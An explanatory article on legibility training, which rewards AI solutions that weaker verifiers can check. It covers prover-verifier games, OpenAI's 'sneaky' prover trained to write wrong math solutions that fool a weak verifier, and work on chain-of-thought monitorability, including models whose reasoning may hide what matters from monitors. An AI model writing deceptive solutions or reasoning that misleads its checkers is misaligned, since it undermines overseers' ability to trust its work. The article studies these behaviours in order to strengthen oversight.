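# Legibility training: rewarding AI solutions that weaker verifiers can check

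## What legibility training is and what it is for

Legibility training rewards an AI model for writing solutions that are correct and that a much weaker checker, usually a small AI model, can verify. The aim is to let people keep checking AI systems' work after the systems become better at it than people are. OpenAI published the main experiment in July 2024. It used grade-school mathematics and also tested whether people with 45 seconds per solution judged the results more accurately.

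One of the problems in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) runs roughly as follows. Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times Aliya's age, and Shawna's father is five times Shawna's age. How old is the father? Here are two solutions, slightly shortened:

- Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 years old, so the father is 5 × 9 = 45.
- Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 years old, so the father is 5 × 15 = 75.

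Both multiplications in the second solution are correct, but one uses the wrong number. It calculates Shawna's age with 5 instead of 3, and the 5 should only be used in the next step, for the father's age. In the full text, the sentence just before the error repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. Someone skimming for bad arithmetic will miss the error. OpenAI had trained the language model that wrote this solution to produce wrong solutions that a weaker model would accept.

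To tell a correct solution from one with a misplaced 5, a checker in a hurry needs steps small enough to compare with the problem one at a time. Such steps make a correct solution quick to confirm and the mistake hard to overlook. The checker shouldn't have to know the answer already, since a checker who can work out 45 doesn't need the solution.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. The working it writes out before answering a problem is called its chain of thought. This working shows how the answer came about, and it can also help the model answer correctly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a mid-sized model to give final answers without intermediate steps, and its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

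In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore tends to learn whatever behavior the rule rewards, even if the designers did not intend to reward it.

Most of this research uses GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues also built at OpenAI. It contains about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Every problem has a known answer, so a program can grade a solution by comparing its final number with that answer.

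In the same paper, a verifier is a model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The researchers had one model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. They trained the verifier on solutions labeled correct whenever the final answer was correct, and noted that some such solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. OpenAI's Shawna example may include such a case. Before any reinforcement learning, the model gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which may have been shorthand for 3 × 3. If the model was instead squaring Aliya's age, the method works only because the age and the multiplier are both 3, and a grader that checks only the final answer, 45, would accept the solution either way.

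### Legibility and its neighbours

Legibility is how reliably a checker can tell from a written solution whether it is correct. This definition follows *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement. The paper calls outputs legible to people if people accept them as correct and can't be fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. It also defines a formal version, checkability, with conditions for accepting correct solutions (completeness) and rejecting wrong ones (soundness).

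Legibility depends on who is checking and how long they have. An argument that a specialist can confirm in an afternoon may be impossible for a student to check in one minute. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility to people as the accuracy of their judgements under a time limit, which they describe as only one of many possible measures.

Legibility differs from persuasiveness, because a persuasive solution convinces the checker whether it is right or wrong. In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for the verifier's score, regardless of whether its answers were correct. They ended each round of this training once fewer than a fifth of the model's answers were right. Cobbe and colleagues had found a milder form of this problem three years earlier. Picking the verifier's top-scoring solution from a larger pool improved results up to about 400 solutions per problem,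 then made them worse. They explained that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that happen to fool the verifier. A high score is therefore evidence of legibility only if the same verifier gives low scores to wrong solutions, including those a model wrote in order to score well.

A solution can also be legible without persuading anyone. Another of OpenAI's wrong answers to the Shawna problem gets Shawna's age right but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. This answer is legible to anyone who knows the multiplication tables, because they can immediately see that it is wrong.

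Legibility is also different from ease of reading. Kirchner and colleagues print a deceptive solution to a problem about two flatmates, Tom and Jerry, who are painting three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the bill. The solution is written in full sentences, adds up the areas correctly, and points out that nobody can buy part of a gallon. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons would be enough, at $75 each. The prose is easy to follow, but a reader without a calculator will probably take the division on trust.

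Checkable writing can also be tiresome. In one correct solution to the Shawna problem, the model first writes that it needs to determine Aliya's age, and then that Aliya is 3 according to the problem. A good writer wouldn't spend two sentences on this, but a checker can check each number against the problem without having to keep anything in mind.

Legibility is also separate from explanation, meaning an account of how the model actually reasoned. Suppose a model arrives at 45 because the problem resembles thousands it has seen before, and then writes out the two multiplications. Anyone can use the text to confirm the answer, but it is a false account of how the model got there. A complete record of the model's internal calculations would be accurate, but no human checker could get through it. Kirchner and colleagues accept that either property can exist without the other, and argue that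 correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right when the worry is a wrong answer, but less obviously so when the worry is the model's aims, because checking every step of a solution reveals little about why the model produced it.

### Why the checker is a weak one

Legibility training is meant to help people judge work by AI systems more capable than they are. In mathematics the gap is already very wide. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more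 Lean code than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof as correct and reports that several independent checking programs accepted it within a day.

The proof is fully legible to a proof-checking program, but almost no human reader can follow it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge himself is still absorbing the mathematics, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

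Lean avoids the problem when somebody can state the claim in a formal language and the model can write the whole argument in it. But AI systems answer most requests in ordinary prose, which no such program can check. Legibility training is for that kind of output. It is a form of scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Like other such methods, it relies on the assumption that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

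The direct approach is to ask people which solutions they can follow and reward the model accordingly. Kirchner and colleagues consider this worthwhile but limited, and they give three reasons for using small models as checkers instead. First, language models already help to judge the output of other language models, and a laboratory can run a small model on far more solutions than it could pay people to read. Second, the researchers could choose a verifier with a hundredth or a thousandth as much computing power behind it as the solution-writing model and observe how the size of the gap mattered, whereas nobody can adjust a person's ability in that way. Third, they expect human feedback on advanced systems to become scarce, and making those systems' output verifiable by weaker models might then at least help people somewhat.

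The first two are good reasons of convenience. The argument for safety depends on the third, which works only if small models and people have trouble with the same things. There was no strong reason to expect that. Cobbe and colleagues had found that verifiers stayed useful even when much smaller than the model they checked, and suspected that such verifiers often relied on coarse rules of thumb instead of checking thoroughly. A solution tailored to a small model's rules of thumb need not be any clearer to a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues write that they were surprised that legibility did seem to carry over to people.

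### The claims that have to hold

A group at OpenAI that called itself the Superalignment Games team ran the 2024 project. The team took the idea of a game between a verifier and a "prover", which writes solutions, from work that Cem Anil and three colleagues published in 2021. The case for the resulting method is a chain of six claims, some much better supported than others.

1. Training a model for right answers alone makes its solutions harder to check. If this is false, there is nothing to repair. OpenAI reports that people working against the clock made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained in this way.
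2. A game can restore legibility. In the game the prover sometimes tries to help the verifier and sometimes tries to deceive it, and the claim is that play settles down only where right solutions convince and wrong ones fail. This is a matter for mathematical proof.
3. Practical training comes close enough to that game. The proof allows the prover to be any function whatever from problems to solutions, and real language models are a much narrower class. Nor does anything guarantee that training will find the point where the game settles.
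4. What helps a small verifier helps a person. Should this fail, the method might still produce good automatic checkers, but people would be no better placed to judge for themselves. Human checkers also make mistakes of their own. Researchers have mostly either used verification to train models or assumed that whoever checks does so correctly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.
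5. The cost is bearable. OpenAI's legible model made only about half the gain in accuracy that training for right answers alone produced, a loss that goes by the name of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 60% of problems solved against 80%. They argue that being correct and being checkable are separate properties, which one model need not learn together. A developer who has to give up a quarter of a model's right answers may well decide against legibility.
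6. The result holds outside easy mathematics. OpenAI used one set of problems, all with known answers, and its training could not have run without those answers. The work that people most need help in checking is often work for which nobody has an answer key.

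## What happens when only right answers are rewarded

The claim that legibility needs repair rests first on one training run. Kirchner and colleagues took a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly tuned on human-written mathematics and trained it on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They used this correctness-only training as the baseline for their own method.

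The researchers trained the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO favours solutions that receive a higher reward than predicted, and it limits how much each update can change the model. The researchers also subtracted a small penalty from the reward, which grew as the model wrote things that the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

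The model became very good at the problems. Its solutions also grew longer because it began solving each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length and, presumably, ended before giving an answer. Contractors were already slower and less accurate on solutions from step 7,000 than on the starting model's.

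### Why the wording can drift

There is a simple reason to expect this. If the correct answer is 45, a clear solution and a garbled one that both end in 45 earn the same reward. The model therefore loses no reward if its writing drifts and becomes less clear during training.

Some changes that make solutions harder to read also make right answers more likely. A model that works a problem twice may catch a mistake, so training will favour the habit even if the result is tedious to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists further ways reinforcement learning might make reasoning harder to follow: limits on length encourage models to write less of it down, and random noise in the updates can shift the wording.

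But the 2024 run did include a penalty for drift, and in theory that penalty is stronger protection than the simple argument allows. Write π₀(z) for the probability that the starting model writes solution z, r(z) for the reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and β for the size of the penalty. In its standard form, training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ideal solution to that problem is

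$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Right solutions all have the same r, so their probabilities rise by the same factor. If the starting model writes clear working nine times as often as garbled working that reaches the same right answer, the ideally trained model would too. So a penalty of any size should preserve the wording of right solutions, even if the reward doesn't depend on wording.

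Real training falls short of this ideal. A model writes a solution piece by piece, and whether the solution will be right isn't settled partway through, so training can't simply select the right solutions from those the model would already have written. It has to instill habits that make right answers more frequent, and when β is small, the penalty is small even if those habits also make the text strange. PPO also learns from samples, so it reinforces an odd phrase that happens to appear in several correct solutions. A larger β would keep the text closer to the starting model's but would probably reduce accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues used the default setting from ChatGPT's training, so their run doesn't show how much legibility a larger β would have preserved.

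The researchers accept that stopping the run earlier could have kept a less accurate but more legible version, but write that they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. Their own run shows why this is difficult, since the training tracked accuracy and the sharp drop came only after the text had already become hard to read. A stopping rule would need a running measure of legibility, and anyone who had one could put it into the reward instead, though it might become unreliable once the model was trained on it.

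The human-written mathematics in the starting model's training didn't prevent the change either, though it may well have delayed it. Kirchner and colleagues tried a starting model without the extra mathematics, but only with their own method, so there is no comparison of correctness-only training with and without it.

### When the reasoning becomes empty

One run on one dataset is weak evidence for a general claim. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the claim on 40 tasks from a collection called ReasoningGym, including geometry, ciphers, small sudokus, and rotating a grid of numbers. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All are small, and old by the standards of 2026. For each task, they trained on 20,000 examples, scored the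 final answer by a fixed rule, and allowed at most 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning.

The researchers measured two things. The first, sufficiency of reasoning, is close to legibility. They deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, then gave the rest to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the steps and report the answer they led to. They did this once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scored 1 if the two answers agreed and 0 otherwise, because complete reasoning should lead to the same answer with or without the question.

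The other measure, causal importance of reasoning, concerns whether the model uses what it writes. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability that it gives the answer it would have given anyway, and p_T is the same probability after all T tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

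Training improved the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that the reasoning will stay useful as the answers improve. But each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks, so these figures don't show that outcome rewards usually lower either one.

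In OpenAI's failure the text grew longer, but here it often shrank to a statement of what the model intended to do. Asked to solve a small sudoku, the trained model writes that it will deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contains each digit once, then answers without writing out any deductions. Llama ended up responding to one kind of number puzzle with "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

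Yu and colleagues suspected that the models didn't need to reason on such tasks, and tested this by training the same model to answer directly. Where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well, averaging five percentage points higher. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 points better. This is good evidence for their explanation. If a model can learn a shortcut inside its network, the reward gives it no reason to write out steps that others could check.

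It also helps explain where outcome rewards did no harm. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, while sufficiency fell on 63% of the others. Sufficiency generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest level of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result. On the task of finding the end of a chain of linked points, a reward that depends only on the last token the model writes can still lead to step-by-step reasoning, but only with suitable training data.

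Still, higher sufficiency is limited evidence of legibility, because the measure uses GPT-4o-mini as a strong reader, while legibility training uses a weak checker. If GPT-4o-mini can't recover an answer from the reasoning, a weaker checker probably can't either, so a low score is informative. A high score only means that the text points to one answer, and the researchers themselves call the measure permissive.

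In one of the paper's own examples of improved reasoning, the trained model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The question asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. That region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Its reasoning is wrong even though it is detailed, full of concrete numbers, and leads clearly to the answer.

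### Attempts at repair

The same study tried two remedies. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had told to write as a teacher would for a student. They then repeated the correctness-only training. Without the examples, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. With two or eight examples it reached between 0.45 and 0.5, with 64 about 0.65, and with 512 about 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from around 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

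So the text a model starts from matters a great deal, at least over training of this length. Across all 40 tasks, those with high sufficiency before training also tended to have it afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.62). This seems at odds with OpenAI's run, in which a model began with clear, human-style mathematics but drifted away from it. Good starting text may slow the drift without stopping it, which would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment tested that. The gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to legibility, because o3-mini's examples taught the small models how to solve the tasks as well as how to write about them.

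For the second remedy, which needs no examples, the researchers added the sufficiency score to the reward for a right answer and weighted the two equally. Sufficiency and causal importance both rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness-only training. Adding causal importance to the reward instead of sufficiency had much the same effect. A model could cheat by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

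This comes close to legibility training, but it lacks an opponent trained to write wrong solutions that lead GPT-4o-mini to a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether a checker would catch such solutions. Some of the new detail is also poor. One model trained this way had to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. Three are enough, but the model counted ten for each of two patterns and then answered −1 because the two counts were equal.

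In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a newer method that needs no checker. They reward reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. They applied this to three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example through compression or training against a monitor, and in all three the reasoning became a better guide to what the model would do. However, a wrong solution can carry just as much information about a wrong answer.

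### Large reasoning models

AI labs now train their main models to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding the outcome. If rewarding only correctness generally made text hard to read, we would expect to see this in the models' reasoning. The most direct evidence of this effect was Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), but it has not held up well.

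Jose ran R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o grade how illegible the reasoning was. The average was 4.30, and much of the output was gibberish. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model, and the average fell to 2.28. No response scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original responses had scored 7 or more. The model also gave more right answers, especially on questions where the first host's version had produced gibberish, so the most likely explanation is that the first host was running R1 badly. Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that his paper doesn't support some of its claims, though he still found some of its other results interesting.

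Legibility is also hard to measure reliably. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to using a language model to judge it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach, examining what a weaker model can do with a stronger one's reasoning.

Reasoning that looks like a private code may be an imitation of people's hasty notes. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches this conclusion about a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning. As the model works through a puzzle, it drops verbs and spaces, slips in some Chinese, and shortens the names of animals. The shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage that takes 92 tokens in shorthand takes 89 written out in full. Some of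 the Chinese even contains a mistake that people easily make when typing, one character swapped for another that sounds the same, which is strange for a model that doesn't type. The essay's conclusion makes a secret language less of a worry, but reasoning written like someone else's hasty notes is still hard to check.

OpenAI's o3 produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and according to the discussion under the essay, it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. One participant, who had helped study o3's reasoning, thought that the repetitive babble came mostly from later safety training, but that words had already taken on new meanings during the earlier reinforcement learning. Others replied that they had seen nothing as strange from any other company's models. Neither side can settle the matter, because companies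 seldom disclose whether they also trained on the reasoning text itself. DeepSeek, for example, tuned R1 on readable reasoning after an earlier version, R1-Zero, was hard to read, so R1's clear prose is weak evidence of what outcome rewards do on their own.

OpenAI has studied a related question in its largest models, which is how well a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can predict features of its behavior, such as cheating. The company's 2025 study found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitors' ability to do this across two major training runs, and improved it in the early steps, though OpenAI warned that much longer runs might turn out differently. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A model with that control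 could write readable reasoning that leaves out the part that matters.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a flawed reward as another possible cause of trouble. This probably explains little of OpenAI's 2024 result, because the solutions became unreadable even though the grade-school problems had definite answers and the grader checked them.

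## Checkability and the game between prover and verifier

To train a checker that convincing wrong solutions can't fool, Kirchner and colleagues drew on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. An interactive proof is an exchange between a trustworthy verifier with little computing power and a possibly dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

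In a common illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the friend keeps answering correctly, the woman can therefore become almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

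Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition. After the exchange, the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. The prover and verifier form a valid proof system if they meet two conditions, with error rates ε_c and ε_s that add up to less than 1:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
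- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

With ten rounds of the ball test, ε_c is 0 and ε_s is 1/1,024. A verifier that accepted everything would have error rates of 0 and 1, which the limit on their sum rules out. Completeness requires only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, which makes it much harder to test.

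The secret coin tosses matter because, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, randomness and interaction let a verifier check some claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. Legibility training uses a more limited exchange, in which the prover writes one solution and the verifier can't ask questions about it.

### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

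Kirchner and colleagues adapted the definition to a verifier that judges solutions. Write π(x) for the solution that prover π gives to problem x, and v(x, z) for the verifier score of a solution z, which lies between 0 and 1. Let c(x, z) be 1 if z is correct, meaning that its final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The prover is checkable by the verifier if

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \text{ and } v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \text{ for every } x$$

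$$\text{Soundness:}\quad v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \text{ whenever } c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0, \text{ for every } x \text{ and every } \pi' \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier gives each of its solutions the top score. This combines being right with being convincing, which Kim and Lee prefer to separate. Soundness means that no prover in the family H can write a wrong solution that scores above zero. Because correctness depends only on the final answer, neither condition requires the verifier to reject a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

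The family H contains models similar to the helpful prover in size, architecture and training. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to this family because they ask whether one system can trust another of a known kind. The verifier therefore only has to withstand the sort of model people would ask for answers. The limit is also practical, because a definition that covered every possible text would probably exclude every verifier anyone could train. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build neural networks that no input can fool, with limited success.

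The drawback is that a verifier that is sound against one model may not be sound against its successor. The definition also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for misleading text by some other method. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that cryptographers accept a similar compromise. In their terms, a "proof" must withstand provers with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" only has to withstand provers with realistic limits and can take less work to check.

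In their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues relax both conditions further. They look for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually convincing, and a verifier that rarely accepts the wrong solutions that can be found with limited adversarial training.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

The game that OpenAI adapted comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Their verifier answers a yes-or-no question x after reading a single message z from the prover. The prover always argues for yes, so it helps when the true answer y is yes and deceives when it is no. With 1 standing for yes, the losses that the verifier and prover try to minimise are

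$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1 \mid x,z)\right]$$

where p_v is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The verifier's loss is zero when it is certain of the true answer, and the prover's is zero when the verifier is certain of yes. Either loss grows without limit as the relevant probability approaches zero.

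Each player chooses a strategy, which for a neural network is a set of weights. The outcome depends on who chooses first and on whether the players see the question before choosing. If they choose at the same time, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If one player commits first, the natural outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the follower responds as well as it can to the leader's strategy and the leader chooses with that response in mind.

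Anil and colleagues compared all eight orders. They assumed that at least one of the verifier's available strategies was complete and sound, and asked whether an equilibrium would guarantee that the verifier used such a strategy.

| Order of events | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Nothing |
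| Both players together, then question | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | Flood-the-zone |
| The four orders in which the question comes before the verifier's choice | No | Trivial verifier |

Suppose a verifier has to decide whether 221 is prime, and sees this question before choosing a strategy. Since 221 is 13 × 17, the verifier can get zero loss by always answering "no". This trivial verifier ignores the prover's message and would be wrong about 223, which is prime, because it hasn't learned to check anything.

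Flood-the-zone, which Anil and colleagues named after a disinformation tactic, happens when the prover commits first. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to say which it is from the prover's message alone. The prover can pass on the true digit or send a 2 every time. If it passes on the digit, the verifier's best response is to believe it. The verifier then gives no probability to 1 when the input is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends 2, the verifier can do no better than give each digit a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is only log 2. So a prover that commits first will send uninformative messages.

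The coordination problem can arise in the same game when both players choose at the same time. Suppose the prover always sends 2, and the verifier picks each answer with probability one half, whatever the message. The verifier gains nothing by paying attention, since the messages carry no information, and the prover gains nothing by sending better ones, since the verifier ignores them. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the two could have used a good protocol.

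These problems disappear when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it sees the question. If that strategy accepts a false proof, the prover's best response is to send that proof, which increases the verifier's loss. Rejecting every proof of some true claim also increases its loss. Only a complete and sound strategy brings the loss to zero, because the prover's best response is then to send genuine proofs wherever they exist, so the verifier does best to choose such a strategy. In the game with digits, it accepts only the message 1, since the prover can send 1 only when the input is 1.

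### Two small experiments

Training a network to anticipate its opponent's best response takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues instead updated the two players in turn, aiming for a Nash equilibrium. They reasoned that every equilibrium in which the verifier leads is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether the verifier still performed well as the leader.

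For the test, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a separate attack, they dropped the prover and used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the message directly, to try to make the verifier as likely as possible to accept. They needed these attacks because a verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking the proof, by learning to spot some accidental pattern in the messages a prover sends when its answer is wrong.

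Their first task was a digit version of the game with 16 possible messages. The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and no false ones under both attacks. However, the researchers had trained the verifier until its precision and recall reached 1, so the perfect score shows that training can find a good protocol in this game, but not how reliably it does so.

The other task, FindThePlus, used images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels, each containing a plus sign three pixels across. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could see only small parts of the image, and the prover's message specified where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected the claim.

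The frozen verifier again accepted every true claim. Its precision was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages. Anil and colleagues also trained a verifier with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer. This verifier's recall was also 1.0, but they report a precision of 0 under both attacks. That can't be precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because this verifier accepted all the true ones. The captions also label the number specificity, the share of false claims that a verifier rejects, which makes more sense and would mean that this verifier accepted every false claim.

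The size of this contrast is good evidence that an adversary matters. The 0.99 is less informative about reliability, because it comes from the best point in the best of four training runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks may have missed some false proofs.

### OpenAI's theorem

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to problems with many possible answers. One prover now plays two roles, writing a solution h(x) to each problem x in the helpful role and a solution s(x) in the sneaky role. The verifier's loss l(v, c) compares its score v with the solution's correctness c, and is zero only when they are equal. The overall loss is the average over problems, with equal weight on the two roles.

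The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. A solution fits the role (q = 1) if the helpful prover gives a right answer or the sneaky prover gives a wrong one. The theorem requires only that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score earns more.

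According to Theorem 1, a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium that the verifier leads. The theorem's assumptions are that a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution.

To prove the claim in one direction, suppose that the verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound. The helpful prover is always right, so it already gets the top score. Every wrong solution scores zero, so the sneaky prover does equally well with any of them and would do worse with a right answer. The verifier scores every solution correctly, so its loss is zero. No player can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

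In the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by changing its solution to that problem alone. If it got a problem right but the verifier didn't give the solution full marks, the verifier's loss wouldn't be zero. Both cases contradict the assumptions, so completeness holds.

Suppose soundness fails, so some wrong solution to some problem scores above zero. The sneaky prover can't be writing that solution, because the verifier's loss would then be positive. It must be writing either a wrong solution that scores zero or a right one, which doesn't fit its role. It would get a higher reward by switching to the wrong solution that scores above zero, so the players aren't at an equilibrium.

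### Where the assumptions may fail

The proof assumes a verifier with zero loss at equilibrium, but a weak verifier may have no strategy that achieves this. In the paint problem, 1,150 square feet need paint and a gallon covers 400. If the provers can write only two solutions, one giving the division as 2.875 and the other as 3.25, and the verifier can't divide, it has to give both the same score. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, its best score is one half, and neither prover can change that. This is an equilibrium, but the wrong solution scores 0.5 when soundness requires 0.

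A longer solution could help if the verifier can multiply. The helpful prover could point out that 2 × 400 is 800, which is too little, and that 3 × 400 is 1,200, which is enough. The verifier could then accept only solutions that include such a check, and its loss could reach zero. Legibility training is supposed to achieve this. But it requires a form of solution that the verifier can check, and the theorem doesn't specify which problems have one.

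Kim and Lee explicitly assume, in the proof for their own version of the game, that a perfect classifier of solutions exists, which is a stronger assumption than they need. A perfect classifier could grade an answer without seeing any working, so an explanation would add little. Anil and colleagues' assumption is weaker and more plausible, since a complete and sound verifier may reject correct answers whose working is unclear.

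Even if a suitable verifier exists, it may be hard to train. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers verifiers that must reject all faulty reasoning, including kinds absent from their training data. The number of examples they need can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, unless each problem has only a few approved proofs. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, show that in some cases, allowing one more wrong acceptance during learning avoids an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model checking work near the limit of its own competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones.

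The proof also depends on the assumption that provers can be any function. It twice has a prover change its solution to one problem and leave the others alone. A neural network can't generally do this, because the same weights produce all its solutions. A model that fools the verifier on one problem may do worse on the rest, so training may never favour it, and the verifier's weakness remains. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local equilibrium.

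### Average errors and worst-case errors

Anil and colleagues' result covers only protocols that never accept a false claim. For proof systems with nonzero error rates, being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid, according to Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7.

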